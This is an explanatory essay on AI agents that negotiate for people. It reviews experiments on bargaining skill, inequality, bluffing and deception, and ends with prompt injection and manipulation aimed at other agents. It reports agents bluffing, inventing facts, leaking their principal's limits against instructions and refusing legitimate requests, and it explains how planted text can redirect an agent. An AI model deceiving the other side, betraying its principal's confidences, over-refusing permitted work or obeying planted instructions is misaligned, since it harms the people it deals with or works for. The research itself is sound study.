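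The researchers paid 216 people to play 144 games, then replayed each game from the same starting position with language models and with *Bayesian agents*, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might have. Whenever somebody accepts or refuses an offer, it rules out the combinations that don't fit that response. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

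Groups of Bayesian agents realised 74–80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people realised 59% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed below 46% in every version.

People and GPT-4o reached their similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Many of their offers would have left them worse off, and the other models usually accepted. Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused.

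A generous player loses little in a group where everyone is generous, because the others also give it too much. It would lose a lot against a Bayesian agent, which would take the extra chips and give none back. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their totals don't show how the models would do against a tougher opponent. The two language models also date from 2024.

Accepting too readily can also make an agent miss a better trade later, as GPT-4o often did. Qian and colleagues give the example of a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10. The player swapped nine red chips for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn someone offered ten blue for ten red, which would have gained the player $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

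*LLM Rationalis?* reports a similar weakness in two-party haggling. A seller would accept as little as $225,000 for a house, a buyer would pay up to $235,000, and both knew the asking price was $240,000. People usually settled at $230,000. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 negotiations against themselves. Two of them, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, usually settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. Some seller agents revealed their limit early, against their instructions.

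The researchers also fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer(x) = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn, d the middle of the range of offers, b half the width of that range, a the speed of the concessions and c their timing. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe a negotiator who holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again. The formula for Kasbah's agents can't describe this pattern, because its single exponent only shifts concessions earlier or later.

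Most of the movement falls within 1.32/|a| turns. The researchers' rigidity index is 1 minus that window's share of the whole negotiation. Human sellers scored 0.72 over 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions within about 1.6 turns. GPT-4.1-mini scored close to zero as a buyer, which means it conceded steadily throughout. But a curve with four adjustable numbers will fit almost any path of five or six offers, so the final prices are stronger evidence than the shapes of the curves.

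The prompts printed in the paper partly explain the low prices. They give the buyer a target price of $225,000, and the buyers' agents kept opening there. That is an excellent place for a buyer to start, though the paper treats it as a failure of reasoning. The weakness lay with the sellers' agents, which didn't defend the $240,000 asking price in their own prompts.

Another set of prompts changed how urgently each side needed a deal and what alternatives it had. A buyer with several other houses to choose from should pay less. But when two copies of o4-mini played this scenario with a full description of the house, they typically settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. GPT-4o-mini, given the same description, settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side had the stronger bargaining position.

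The paper tested only four small models from one company, too few to support its conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. Liang and Xu compared weak models with flagship models and found that the stronger ones did negotiate better.

### When one agent is stronger than the other

Liang and Xu also had OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, bargain against the smaller GPT-5-mini. When two copies of GPT-5-mini bargained, the buyer got 41.9% of the surplus. The buyer's share fell to 35.2% when GPT-5.2 replaced the seller and rose to 52.3% when it replaced the buyer. Upgrading one's own agent was therefore worth 7 to 10 percentage points, as long as the other side kept the weaker model. The stronger seller got better terms partly by holding out an average of 0.43 rounds longer.

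The results are less orderly across models from different companies. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus when the three flagship models bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

| Seller's agent | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

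Qwen3-Max is the weakest seller by a wide margin, but it gets more than either rival when it buys from the same seller. Its deals seem to favour the buyer whichever side it is on, which helps a principal who is buying and hurts one who is selling. A firm that chose its agent from a single ranking of negotiating skill would miss this.

Liang and Xu's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. They paired flagships from different companies, and stronger models with weaker ones from the same company, but never a flagship with a weaker model from a rival. Their results show that models of the same rank can bargain very differently, but not whether a weaker model from one company could beat another company's best.

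### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic tested unequal agents with real goods. A Claude model interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions, and each person got a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings and haggled in a channel on the company's Slack. Nobody could step in once trading began.

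Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people brought in and exchanged the goods their agents had traded. Participants learned which one it was after rating the results of all four. In that market, agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

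Each person's model was assigned at random in the mixed markets, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results with each model. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
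| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, compared with $35 for Haiku. Opus had asked $60 and let several interested agents bid the price up, while Haiku had asked $40 and then lowered its price.

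The average price was about $20, so a difference of $2.50 is substantial. People in the real market averaged 5.4 deals each, counting both sales and purchases. At that rate, someone with the weaker model would lose around $14 on prices and also miss some deals. Anthropic warns that this may overstate the effect on prices, since Opus might have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder.

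Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, with a deal that wronged one side at the bottom and a deal that wronged the other side at the top. Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. But an average near the middle is weak evidence, because if the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, deals unfair to buyers and deals unfair to sellers would cancel out.

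The participants also ranked everything they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic rightly says that chance could produce such a split. But with so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, and many of them may have noticed a difference. The disadvantage was probably too small for most people to be sure of it, or too hidden, because they could see the price they paid but not the price a better agent would have got.

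Some employees had asked their agents to bargain aggressively, including one who wanted the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the difference was not statistically significant after Anthropic controlled for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Agents could follow instructions about style, since one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy.

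Instructions can still affect how an agent bargains. Anthropic notes a conflict with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did, and prompts also stood out as a factor in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the discount factor in the prompt influenced the division more than anything else they varied. Giving an agent a number probably changes its bargaining more than giving it a tone, because an asking price or a discount factor bears directly on its next offer, while an agent told to be tough still has to decide what that means for the offer.

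The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap items with colleagues, using their employer's money, and knew they would meet to hand over the goods. One asked the agent not to seem like "a haggler". Both models came from Anthropic, so the results can't be extended to other companies' agents. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. The price effect might be larger among strangers with more at stake, or smaller among firms that check every contract against market prices.

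### Project Swap

Anthropic followed this up in September 2026 with a more controlled market, *Project Swap*. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and then sent an agent onto an open trading floor to pitch the book and strike deals with other people's agents. Everyone was supposed to go home with a summer read they would enjoy.

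Each participant also ranked ten books, which had no equivalent in Project Deal. Anthropic had the participant's agent rank the same books, then checked whether the two lists put each pair in the same order. They agreed on 61% of the 45 pairs, where guessing would average 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It may be, but the agent matched its owner on only about five more pairs than guessing would.

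Suppose two agents swap their owners' books whenever each believes its owner would prefer the other owner's book, and each belief is right 61% of the time. Both owners gain in only 37% of swaps (0.61 × 0.61). In 48%, one owner ends up with a book they like less, and in 15% both do. Real agents can do better by trading only when the difference looks large, but haggling more skilfully won't reveal preferences their owners forgot to mention.

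Anthropic's Project Swap results fit this. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their owners. In the earlier Project Deal, for example, an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The Project Swap results suggest that such mistakes are the main source of loss in this kind of market, and that a longer interview might help a user more than a tougher negotiator.

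The new experiment supports Project Deal's findings on the choice of model. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because Anthropic changed the instructions itself. In Project Deal, participants chose their own instructions, and people who ask for tough bargaining may differ from others in what they own and what they expect to get for it.

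### Training agents on the results of their deals

A company can change how a model bargains by training it further and rewarding it for profit. Chatbots usually learn from people's opinions of their answers. *Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* instead uses a score that a program can compute, such as the seller's profit on a deal.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once. Each buyer has a private budget and sees only its own conversation. The seller has too few messages in total to finish every conversation. Every buyer opens with an offer, and the seller then decides whom to answer. Training rewarded the seller for its surplus and penalized it for going below its minimum price.

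Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a used monitor and receives opening offers of $50, $55 and $45 from three buyers, whose real limits are $60, $65 and $100 respectively. A seller who sends every message to the buyer who offered $55 can get at most $65. A seller who first sends each buyer a question or a high counter-offer might find out that the lowest bidder would pay the most.

General-purpose models, including the most advanced ones that Liu and colleagues tested, tended to make the mistake of focusing on the highest current bid and neglecting the other buyers. The trained seller learned to open with high prices and to probe several buyers before concentrating on one, and it earned substantially more surplus than the untrained models. It kept this advantage with buyers whose bargaining styles and budgets it had not encountered in training.

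Some of this gain is new value. If the monitor goes to the buyer who would pay $100 instead of the one who would pay $65, the surplus rises from $25 to $60. The rest is money transferred from the buyer, as when the seller raises that buyer's price from $70 to $90. A reward for profit encourages both. Only the seller learned in this experiment. If buyers trained their agents too, the seller would probably keep the gain from better searching and lose some of the gain from harder bargaining.

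Liu and colleagues are only partly right that reinforcement learning also improves bargaining between two parties. They cite Bergemann and colleagues and a separate 2026 paper by Liu and others, but the models that Bergemann and colleagues trained got less out of their deals. The small Qwen model that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained did move prices in its favour.

### Do better agents mean more inequality?

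If stronger agents get better terms, and richer people and firms can afford stronger agents, then each deal between them and poorer parties moves a little money from the poor to the rich. Anthropic asks in its account of Project Deal whether better agents will compound existing economic inequalities. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) names greater inequality as one of the main risks of an economy of trading agents, and proposes auctions to allocate resources fairly.

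Project Deal supports only the first half of this. Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes its estimate of their effect credible but also means the experiment can't show who would own the better agent in a real market. If a wealthy homeowner used a free assistant and a plumber paid for a better one, the plumber would have the advantage.

The advantage also depends on the gap between the two agents. In Project Deal, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, these effects would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by 23 cents. So if everyone has the same good model, most of the price advantage disappears, but people may have to pay for upgrades just to avoid falling behind. If the better model cost each side $1 a deal, both would end up about a dollar worse off.

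Cheap access to agents could even make outcomes more equal. People differ greatly in how well they haggle and how much they dislike it, and somebody who always pays the first price quoted could gain a lot from an ordinary agent. But the evidence so far is not encouraging. Qian and colleagues report that, in a marketplace experiment by Imas and colleagues, results varied more when agents negotiated from people's prompts than when people negotiated with each other. Some people write better prompts than others, and an agent keeps following its prompt whether it is good or bad.

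Another reply is that the total surplus may grow enough to make its division less important. Shahidi and colleagues expect lower transaction costs, which would let more sales go ahead. Better models also waste less of the possible surplus. In Liang and Xu's core experiment, the weakest tier realised 91.0% of it and the flagships 98.9%. A household that gets only 40% of the surplus from a sale is still better off if the sale would not otherwise have happened.

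That reply works when the alternative is no deal, but less well when the deal would have happened anyway and only one side has upgraded. GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer fell from 41.9% to 35.2% when it faced GPT-5.2 instead of a copy of itself. Liang and Xu found no significant difference in total surplus between mixed and equal pairs from OpenAI, so the buyer's loss was the seller's gain. Some of the deals that Haiku's users missed in Project Deal may likewise have gone to Opus users.

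The size of the effect will depend on how much trade takes place at negotiated prices. Most household spending is on goods with posted prices, which a stronger agent can't bargain down. The risk is greatest where the two parties haggle and one does so far more often than the other, as with used cars, medical bills or small supply contracts.

In those markets, the gap between a cheap model and an expensive one may matter less than a frequent trader's ability to tune either. A car dealer can test different discount factors on thousands of sales and keep the one that earns most, or train an agent on its own records the way Liu and colleagues trained theirs. A family that buys a car every eight years has no such records. It can make up for this only by using an agent from a company that negotiates for many families, and then it has to trust that company's incentives.

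## Bluffing, concealment and lying between agents

A car dealer's agent can improve its prices by testing discount factors, but it can also try to change what the buyer believes. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a private seller who asks $15,000 for a used car, would accept $12,000, and tells her agent to keep that minimum secret. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $14,000, and the car once needed repairs after a collision.

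*Concealment* is silence about one's own limit. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent just repeats that the owner wants $15,000. A *bluff* is a false statement about the limit, such as "she can't go below $13,500". A *false statement of fact* is about something other than the limit, such as when the agent says that the car has never been in a collision or that somebody has already offered $13,800. A *broken promise* concerns the future, such as when the agent agrees that the car will get new tyres before the handover, but the buyer collects it with the old ones.

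An agent can also deceive without saying anything false. If the buyer asks about collisions and the agent replies that the car passed its inspection last month, the answer may be true and still leave the buyer with a false belief. *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment on agents that negotiate over work assignments, defines deception by behaviour, which avoids having to decide whether a program can intend anything. In its definition, an agent attempts to deceive another if it systematically tries to make the other believe something false, whether by lying, framing or omission.

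Promises are also a problem when an agent makes them for somebody else without that person's agreement. Some agents in *Trilemma* tried to win the better assignment for their employee by offering a favour in return, such as help with a review. These offers contained no false statement, but neither employee had approved them.

### What people and courts tolerate

| Conduct in the car sale | Common view among negotiators | US law |
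|---|---|---|
| Silence about the $12,000 minimum | Acceptable | Lawful |
| "She can't go below $13,500" | Mostly acceptable | No liability |
| "Somebody has offered $13,800" (untrue) | Often wrong, but seldom a reason to cancel the deal | Unsettled |
| "It has never been in a collision" (untrue) | Wrong, and a reason to cancel | Grounds for cancellation or damages |
| Agreed tyres never fitted | Often wrong | Breach of contract, so the seller owes compensation |

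Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska, in *Does It Matter What People Lie About?*, asked 830 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about nine lies in business negotiations. Only 7% of the Italians and 7% of the Americans said it was immoral to lie about a reservation price. Among the Germans recruited online, 8% would let the other side cancel a contract over such a lie, compared with 84% for a lie about how well a machine performs. Americans condemned a seller for inventing a rival offer about as often as for lying about the machine, but were much less willing to let the other side cancel the contract over it.

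When a negotiator makes a false statement, American courts ask whether a reasonable person would have relied on it. *The Law of Bargaining* (Korobkin, Moffitt and Welsh, 2004) describes an insurance adjuster who falsely said that $900 was "all he could pay". He was not liable, because no sensible negotiator believes such claims. A seller can say that a car gets "good gas mileage", but cannot falsely claim that it gets 80 miles per gallon. Courts have occasionally punished negotiators for inventing rival offers, though Sherwood notes in *A Lie Is a Lie* that such rulings are very few.

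Sellers take a greater risk by staying silent about a defect than about a price. They generally have no duty to volunteer information, but some courts require them to disclose serious defects that a buyer could not easily discover. All courts treat a misleading half-truth as a false statement. German law is stricter about lies. Jung and colleagues explain that any deliberate lie about a fact can be grounds for cancelling the contract if it led the other party to sign, even if it did no harm.

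The American rule on bluffs assumes that the listener discounts them. Human hagglers usually do, but a language model may not.

### Dishonest agents that got worse deals

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured how honestly agents described their limits and how readily other agents believed them. For a kilogram of rice, one of the groceries in their experiment, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so some price was always acceptable to both. Each round worked like the double auction, with any deal made at the midpoint of the two offers.

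The experiment had four information conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from. Five models played against copies of themselves, 80 times in each condition.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could see the true limits, then scored each conversation. It rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 means concealment. The informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3, so they typically went further than concealment. It also rated credulity from 0 (complete distrust) through 2 (critical evaluation) to 4 (trust against one's own interest). The uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7, so they were somewhat too trusting.

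These scores are rough. One researcher rated 20 conversations without seeing the models' scores, and gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time. The researcher was also stricter on average than all three models used as judges. In one conversation, a buyer agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 said that most stores sold the same bottled water for "well under $4", although its instructions gave $4.88 as the price it could always get elsewhere. GPT-5.2 scored this as misleading but technically true, which seems lenient. The finding that informed agents are systematically dishonest is therefore more reliable than any individual score.

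Their dishonesty did not get them better deals. The table shows each side's share of the surplus when both agents knew both limits and when only that side knew them.

| Model | Seller, both informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, both informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 52% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 56% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 53% | 37% |
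| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 56% | 35% |

Agents did worse in all ten comparisons when only they knew both sides' limits. The opening offers help explain this. If the rice seller's limit is $1.65, a buyer who knows only the range it falls in might open at $1.38, which the seller can't accept. About two thirds of uninformed buyers opened below the seller's limit. These offers weren't bluffs, because the buyers didn't know the seller couldn't accept them, but they pulled the negotiation in the buyers' favour. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more.

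This doesn't quite show that lying fails to help, because the experiment has no honest informed agents for comparison. The closest test is a version in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues blocked all messages between copies of GPT-5.2. An informed seller's share then rose from about 32% to 40%, and an informed buyer's hardly changed. So talking did not help the informed side, but blocking the messages also silenced the other agent. A cleaner test would tell half of the informed agents not to mention their limits and keep their opponents' instructions the same.

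An individual bluff can still work. The Opus 4.7 seller that overstated its minimum by about a dollar was selling bread to a buyer whose limit was $2.64, and neither agent knew the other's limit. The seller would have accepted $1.32, but it said that $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time" and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus.

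After a small Qwen model was trained for profit as a buyer, it got much lower prices, mostly through what it said. In one training run for sellers, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer typically lost money, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by 28 percentage points. When the same model learned both roles together, the total gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus.

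The drop in the trained sellers' honesty scores may partly reflect their prices. One jointly trained seller asked $7.00 for salt that the buyer valued at $6.17, with a bland message about finding "a mutually agreeable deal". The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty, although it made no claim about its limit in the published messages.

The claim that agents lie because lying is profitable explains the behaviour of untrained models poorly, since they mislead even though it seems to bring them nothing. It is still a reasonable prediction about agents that firms train or select for profit, but the evidence for this comes from a single small model, and a larger one might find more profitable tactics than lying.

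### A market where lying always paid

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied lies about the goods themselves. Ten sellers' agents and ten buyers' agents, all running on the older GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and the buyer discovered the truth only after paying. The platform set the prices, so each sale had a fixed result:

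| Goods | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$4 |

Bad items were also cheaper to make. With its budget of $18 a round, a seller could make four good items and earn $16, or make nine bad ones, lie about them all and earn $54.

In the basic market, only ratings discouraged cheating. Buyers gave each purchase a thumbs up or down, and the totals appeared after a delay. In every round, the researchers asked each seller about five known weaknesses of rating systems. All sellers said they would switch to low quality in a final round, and 63% would drop a damaged identity and start again under a new one. Fewer chose to sell low quality before buyers had any ratings (43%), build a reputation with low prices, possibly to exploit it later (23%), or cheat while bad ratings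 were still on their way (16%).

These answers are weak evidence of what the sellers planned. The questions were hypothetical, with two options each, and the one about a new identity included the premise that the seller had already committed fraud. Selling low quality in the last round isn't deceptive if the seller advertises it as low. The sellers' prompts also instructed them to maximise profit and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked, so they were free to lie from the start.

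The sellers lied in 26% of listings in one set of runs and 13% in another. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so, so no seller lost a sale because of bad ratings, and one interested only in profit would have lied in every listing.

Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, called a warrant. A seller who advertised high quality could stake $8, and a buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A seller who lies under a warrant earns $6 if the buyer doesn't challenge the claim and loses $2 if the buyer does. If buyers challenge such lies with probability p, the seller earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 an honest seller earns once p exceeds one quarter.

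With warrants, false sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, or from 13% to 3% of all sales. Buyers' total gains rose from $776 to $1,485. Sellers' profits rose too, from $1,234 to $1,625, because they made many more high-quality goods.

But the penalty doesn't seem to have caused this directly. The 14 remaining false sales earned $84, exactly $6 each, so apparently no seller lost a deposit. Warrants were also optional, and buyers still bought everything, so a seller could have kept lying without a warrant and earned as much as before. Sellers may have wrongly expected buyers to avoid goods without a warrant. Or they may have reacted to the wording of the new rules, which described some listings as honest and others as misleading. Running the market with the same text and a deposit of zero would help to tell these explanations apart.

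The researchers also posted alerts to the sellers about rising fees, a price war or an overdue loan. With ratings alone, sellers made 7 to 10 false sales per run, compared with 46 without alerts. Sellers could also message each other in these runs, which may explain the drop better than the alerts do. With warrants, sellers made no false sales after the fee alert and one per run after the loan alert, but eight during the price war.

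### Strategy, imitation or error

An agent may make a false statement as a strategy to get a better deal. It may also be imitating human haggling, in which people often claim to have tight budgets or other customers. Or it may have made an error, such as mixing up a price.

The best evidence that agents mislead strategically comes from Liang and Xu's supply negotiations. A retailer with high demand gains if the manufacturer believes that demand is low, while a retailer with low demand has an incentive to reveal it. The researchers classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn. On average, high-demand retailers tried to pass for low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, and low-demand retailers did so in only 1.3%. Error alone would not produce such a difference. But the high-demand agents always had an incentive to mislead and usually didn't act on it.

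The grocery experiment fits imitation better, since the agents misled without getting better prices. When the bread seller told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, its private note described the offer as a way to signal that a deal was close, so it hadn't confused $2.30 with its real limit. The notes don't show whether the seller was acting strategically or imitating people, because people's accounts of haggling include plans as well as bluffs, and an agent could imitate both. Agents also make errors, as when a banana seller on GPT-5.2 told the buyer that $1.20 was its "bare-minimum", which was true and gave away its limit.

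Invented personal details are harder to classify. In the same experiment, one buyer's agent said it bought bananas regularly and was comparing prices around town, and another said it wanted bottled water for a trip. Some of these details may have come from the personas in the agents' prompts. In a real purchase, the same statement could be true of the principal or made up.

If nobody supplied it, the trip looks more like imitation than strategy. It sounds natural, but it hints that the buyer needs the water soon, which weakens the buyer's position. The claim about comparing prices helps the buyer, as do the outside options that o4-mini invented in house sales. A single message can't settle the matter, but experiments could:

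- If the price is fixed and the agent can only accept or refuse, strategic details should disappear, while imitated ones should remain.
- Over many negotiations, strategic details should mostly help the principal, while errors should help and hurt about equally.
- Repeating the principal's true circumstances before every message should reduce errors, but not deliberate inventions.

A false story about a sick child could persuade a seller to give up several hundred dollars, and under the German rule it might be enough to undo the sale. Other false details may seem harmless. Jung and colleagues tested, among other lies, a negotiator's false claim to belong to a football fan club. In all three countries, people were more likely to call it immoral than to want the contract cancelled.

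### Should an agent bluff for its principal?

The case for loyalty starts from the duties any representative owes a client. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises these duties in American law as acting loyally, staying within one's authority, keeping confidences and dealing candidly and diligently with the client. Language models often fail in these duties because they try to help whoever is talking to them. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget in a rental negotiation. In Li and Shi's car example, the agent reveals the owner's $12,000 minimum, then agrees to $11,500 and adds that the owner is "pretty motivated".

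These duties require concealment, which is already difficult. Li and Shi tested 13 models and found that nine mostly kept secrets while still following their principals' legitimate requests. Three others failed more than half of the tests because they refused too much, for example by declining to summarise the owner's notes for her. Li and Shi's prompts and training could reduce leaks or unnecessary refusals, but reducing one increased the other.

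Defenders of bluffing say that loyalty to a client can require it. The law professor James J. White, quoted in *The Ethics of Negotiation*, called misleading an opponent about one's limit "the essence of negotiation", and the professional rules for American lawyers tolerate it. If a human lawyer may falsely say that a client won't take less than $13,500, an agent that refuses to do so seems to serve its client worse. Silence can also give the limit away, because if an agent says "she can't go lower" only when that is true, a buyer may infer from its silence that she can.

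The case for honesty is that the buyer is also a person, or represents one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its models to be helpful without being deceptive. A passage reproduced in *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which includes the other side in a negotiation. Claude may still withhold information. Zvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes one of Anthropic's reasons, which is that people need to be able to trust what AI tells them as it becomes more capable and influential. Practice falls well short of this aim, since Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score in the grocery experiment.

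The usual defence of bluffing, that it deceives nobody because both sides expect it, is persuasive for two experienced dealers but less so for a family buying its second car, or for agents that tend to believe what they are told. An agent can keep its silence from revealing anything about its owner's limit by refusing every question about that limit, even when a truthful answer would help.

Sherwood goes further, arguing that lies in business negotiation are unnecessary and usually hurt the liar. The evidence from untrained agents is consistent with this, but the trained buyer got lower prices, which is a counterexample. An honest agent might do well against today's ordinary models but badly against one that a rival had trained for profit. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* therefore puts more weight on building trust and on institutions that make honesty safe.

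An agent can be honest without telling the other side everything, and full openness can leave both sides worse off even when nobody lies. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that knew each other's exact limits with agents that knew only that a deal was possible. It scored each negotiation from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. Knowing the exact limits raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 realised 95% of the possible gains when it knew only how the traders ranked, and 64% when it knew their exact limits.

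Concealment is the easiest policy to defend, because it protects the principal without giving the other side a false belief. The owner of the car can also get some of the benefit of a bluff without bluffing, by keeping her $12,000 minimum to herself and forbidding the agent to accept less than $13,500 without asking her. The agent can then truthfully say that it has no authority to go lower. However, a buyer who will pay at most $13,000 may leave before the agent has asked her. And if she chose the figure only so that the agent could quote it, she is still trying to make the buyer believe something false about what she would accept.

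## Attacks on the other side's agent and exploitation of its biases

A bluff works on what the other side believes about the deal. When the other side is a program, a seller can also work on how that program chooses. Suppose a family asks its agent to order dinner from one of three restaurants. A restaurant has three routes to that agent:

- *Persuasion* gives the agent a reason to pick the restaurant, such as an award or good reviews, which may be true or false.
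- *Exploiting a bias* relies on a regular habit in how the agent chooses. If it tends to take the first offer it gets, the restaurant only has to answer faster.
- *Prompt injection* plants text in a message or listing so that a language model treats it as an instruction, as though the family had changed its order.

The first two also work on people, which is why restaurants advertise and supermarkets put profitable goods at eye level. Prompt injection has no close human counterpart. The nearest is a forged note from the boss, which works only if the reader is wrong about who wrote it. Someone who finds a command in a menu knows that the restaurant wrote it, and would just think it odd. A language model receives the family's instructions and the restaurant's menu as one stream of text, and has to work out which sentences to obey. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*,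 adds that because developers design these models to follow instructions, the models may comply with a request that a person would recognise as improper.

The defences differ too. The agent can check a claimed award against a public list, and it can wait for all three offers before choosing, but to resist a planted instruction it has to disregard a sentence it has already read. Identity checks and signed mandates can limit how much a fooled agent spends, but they don't stop it from picking the wrong restaurant.

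### A simulated market with agents on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tried all three routes in an artificial market that Microsoft built and released for other researchers. Every customer and every business has an agent. Of the five possible actions, both kinds of agent can send text messages and receive messages, only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can send order proposals. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. One version has Mexican restaurants and the other has home-improvement contractors. Each comes in two sizes, with 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

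A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacks any of these is worthless to the customer. The customer's gain, or utility, is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the whole request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, a customer who wants it with live music values the meal at $22. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant with live music gives a utility of $12. Buying it for $9 at a restaurant without music gives −$9, so a bad match costs much more than a slightly high price.

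*Consumer welfare* is the sum of all the customers' utilities. Under "perfect search", the market gives each agent the three businesses that best match the request, and the agent only has to ask about details and choose. GPT-4.1 and several other models came close to the highest possible consumer welfare in this condition. Under ordinary search, the agent writes its own query and gets pages of ten results, ranked by how well the menu matches. The leading commercial models still did better than buying at random from any business with the right items, or buying from the cheapest of those, but they did not beat a random choice among the businesses that met the whole request.

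Longer lists of results reduced welfare. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 cut it by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that Sonnet 4's total fell from about 1,800 to 600, or from $18 to $6 a customer. GPT-4o's total fell the least, but it started lower, at about 1,550. GPT-4.1 still reached about 1,700 with the longest list.

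Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list, more than a hundred per customer, but its total still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suggest that extra conversations with unsuitable businesses add to the text the model has to keep track of and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

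### Manipulative text

The researchers then let a business put manipulative text in its description. They compared an honest description with three kinds of persuasion (invented awards, invented popularity and scare stories about rivals) and with a milder and a stronger prompt injection.

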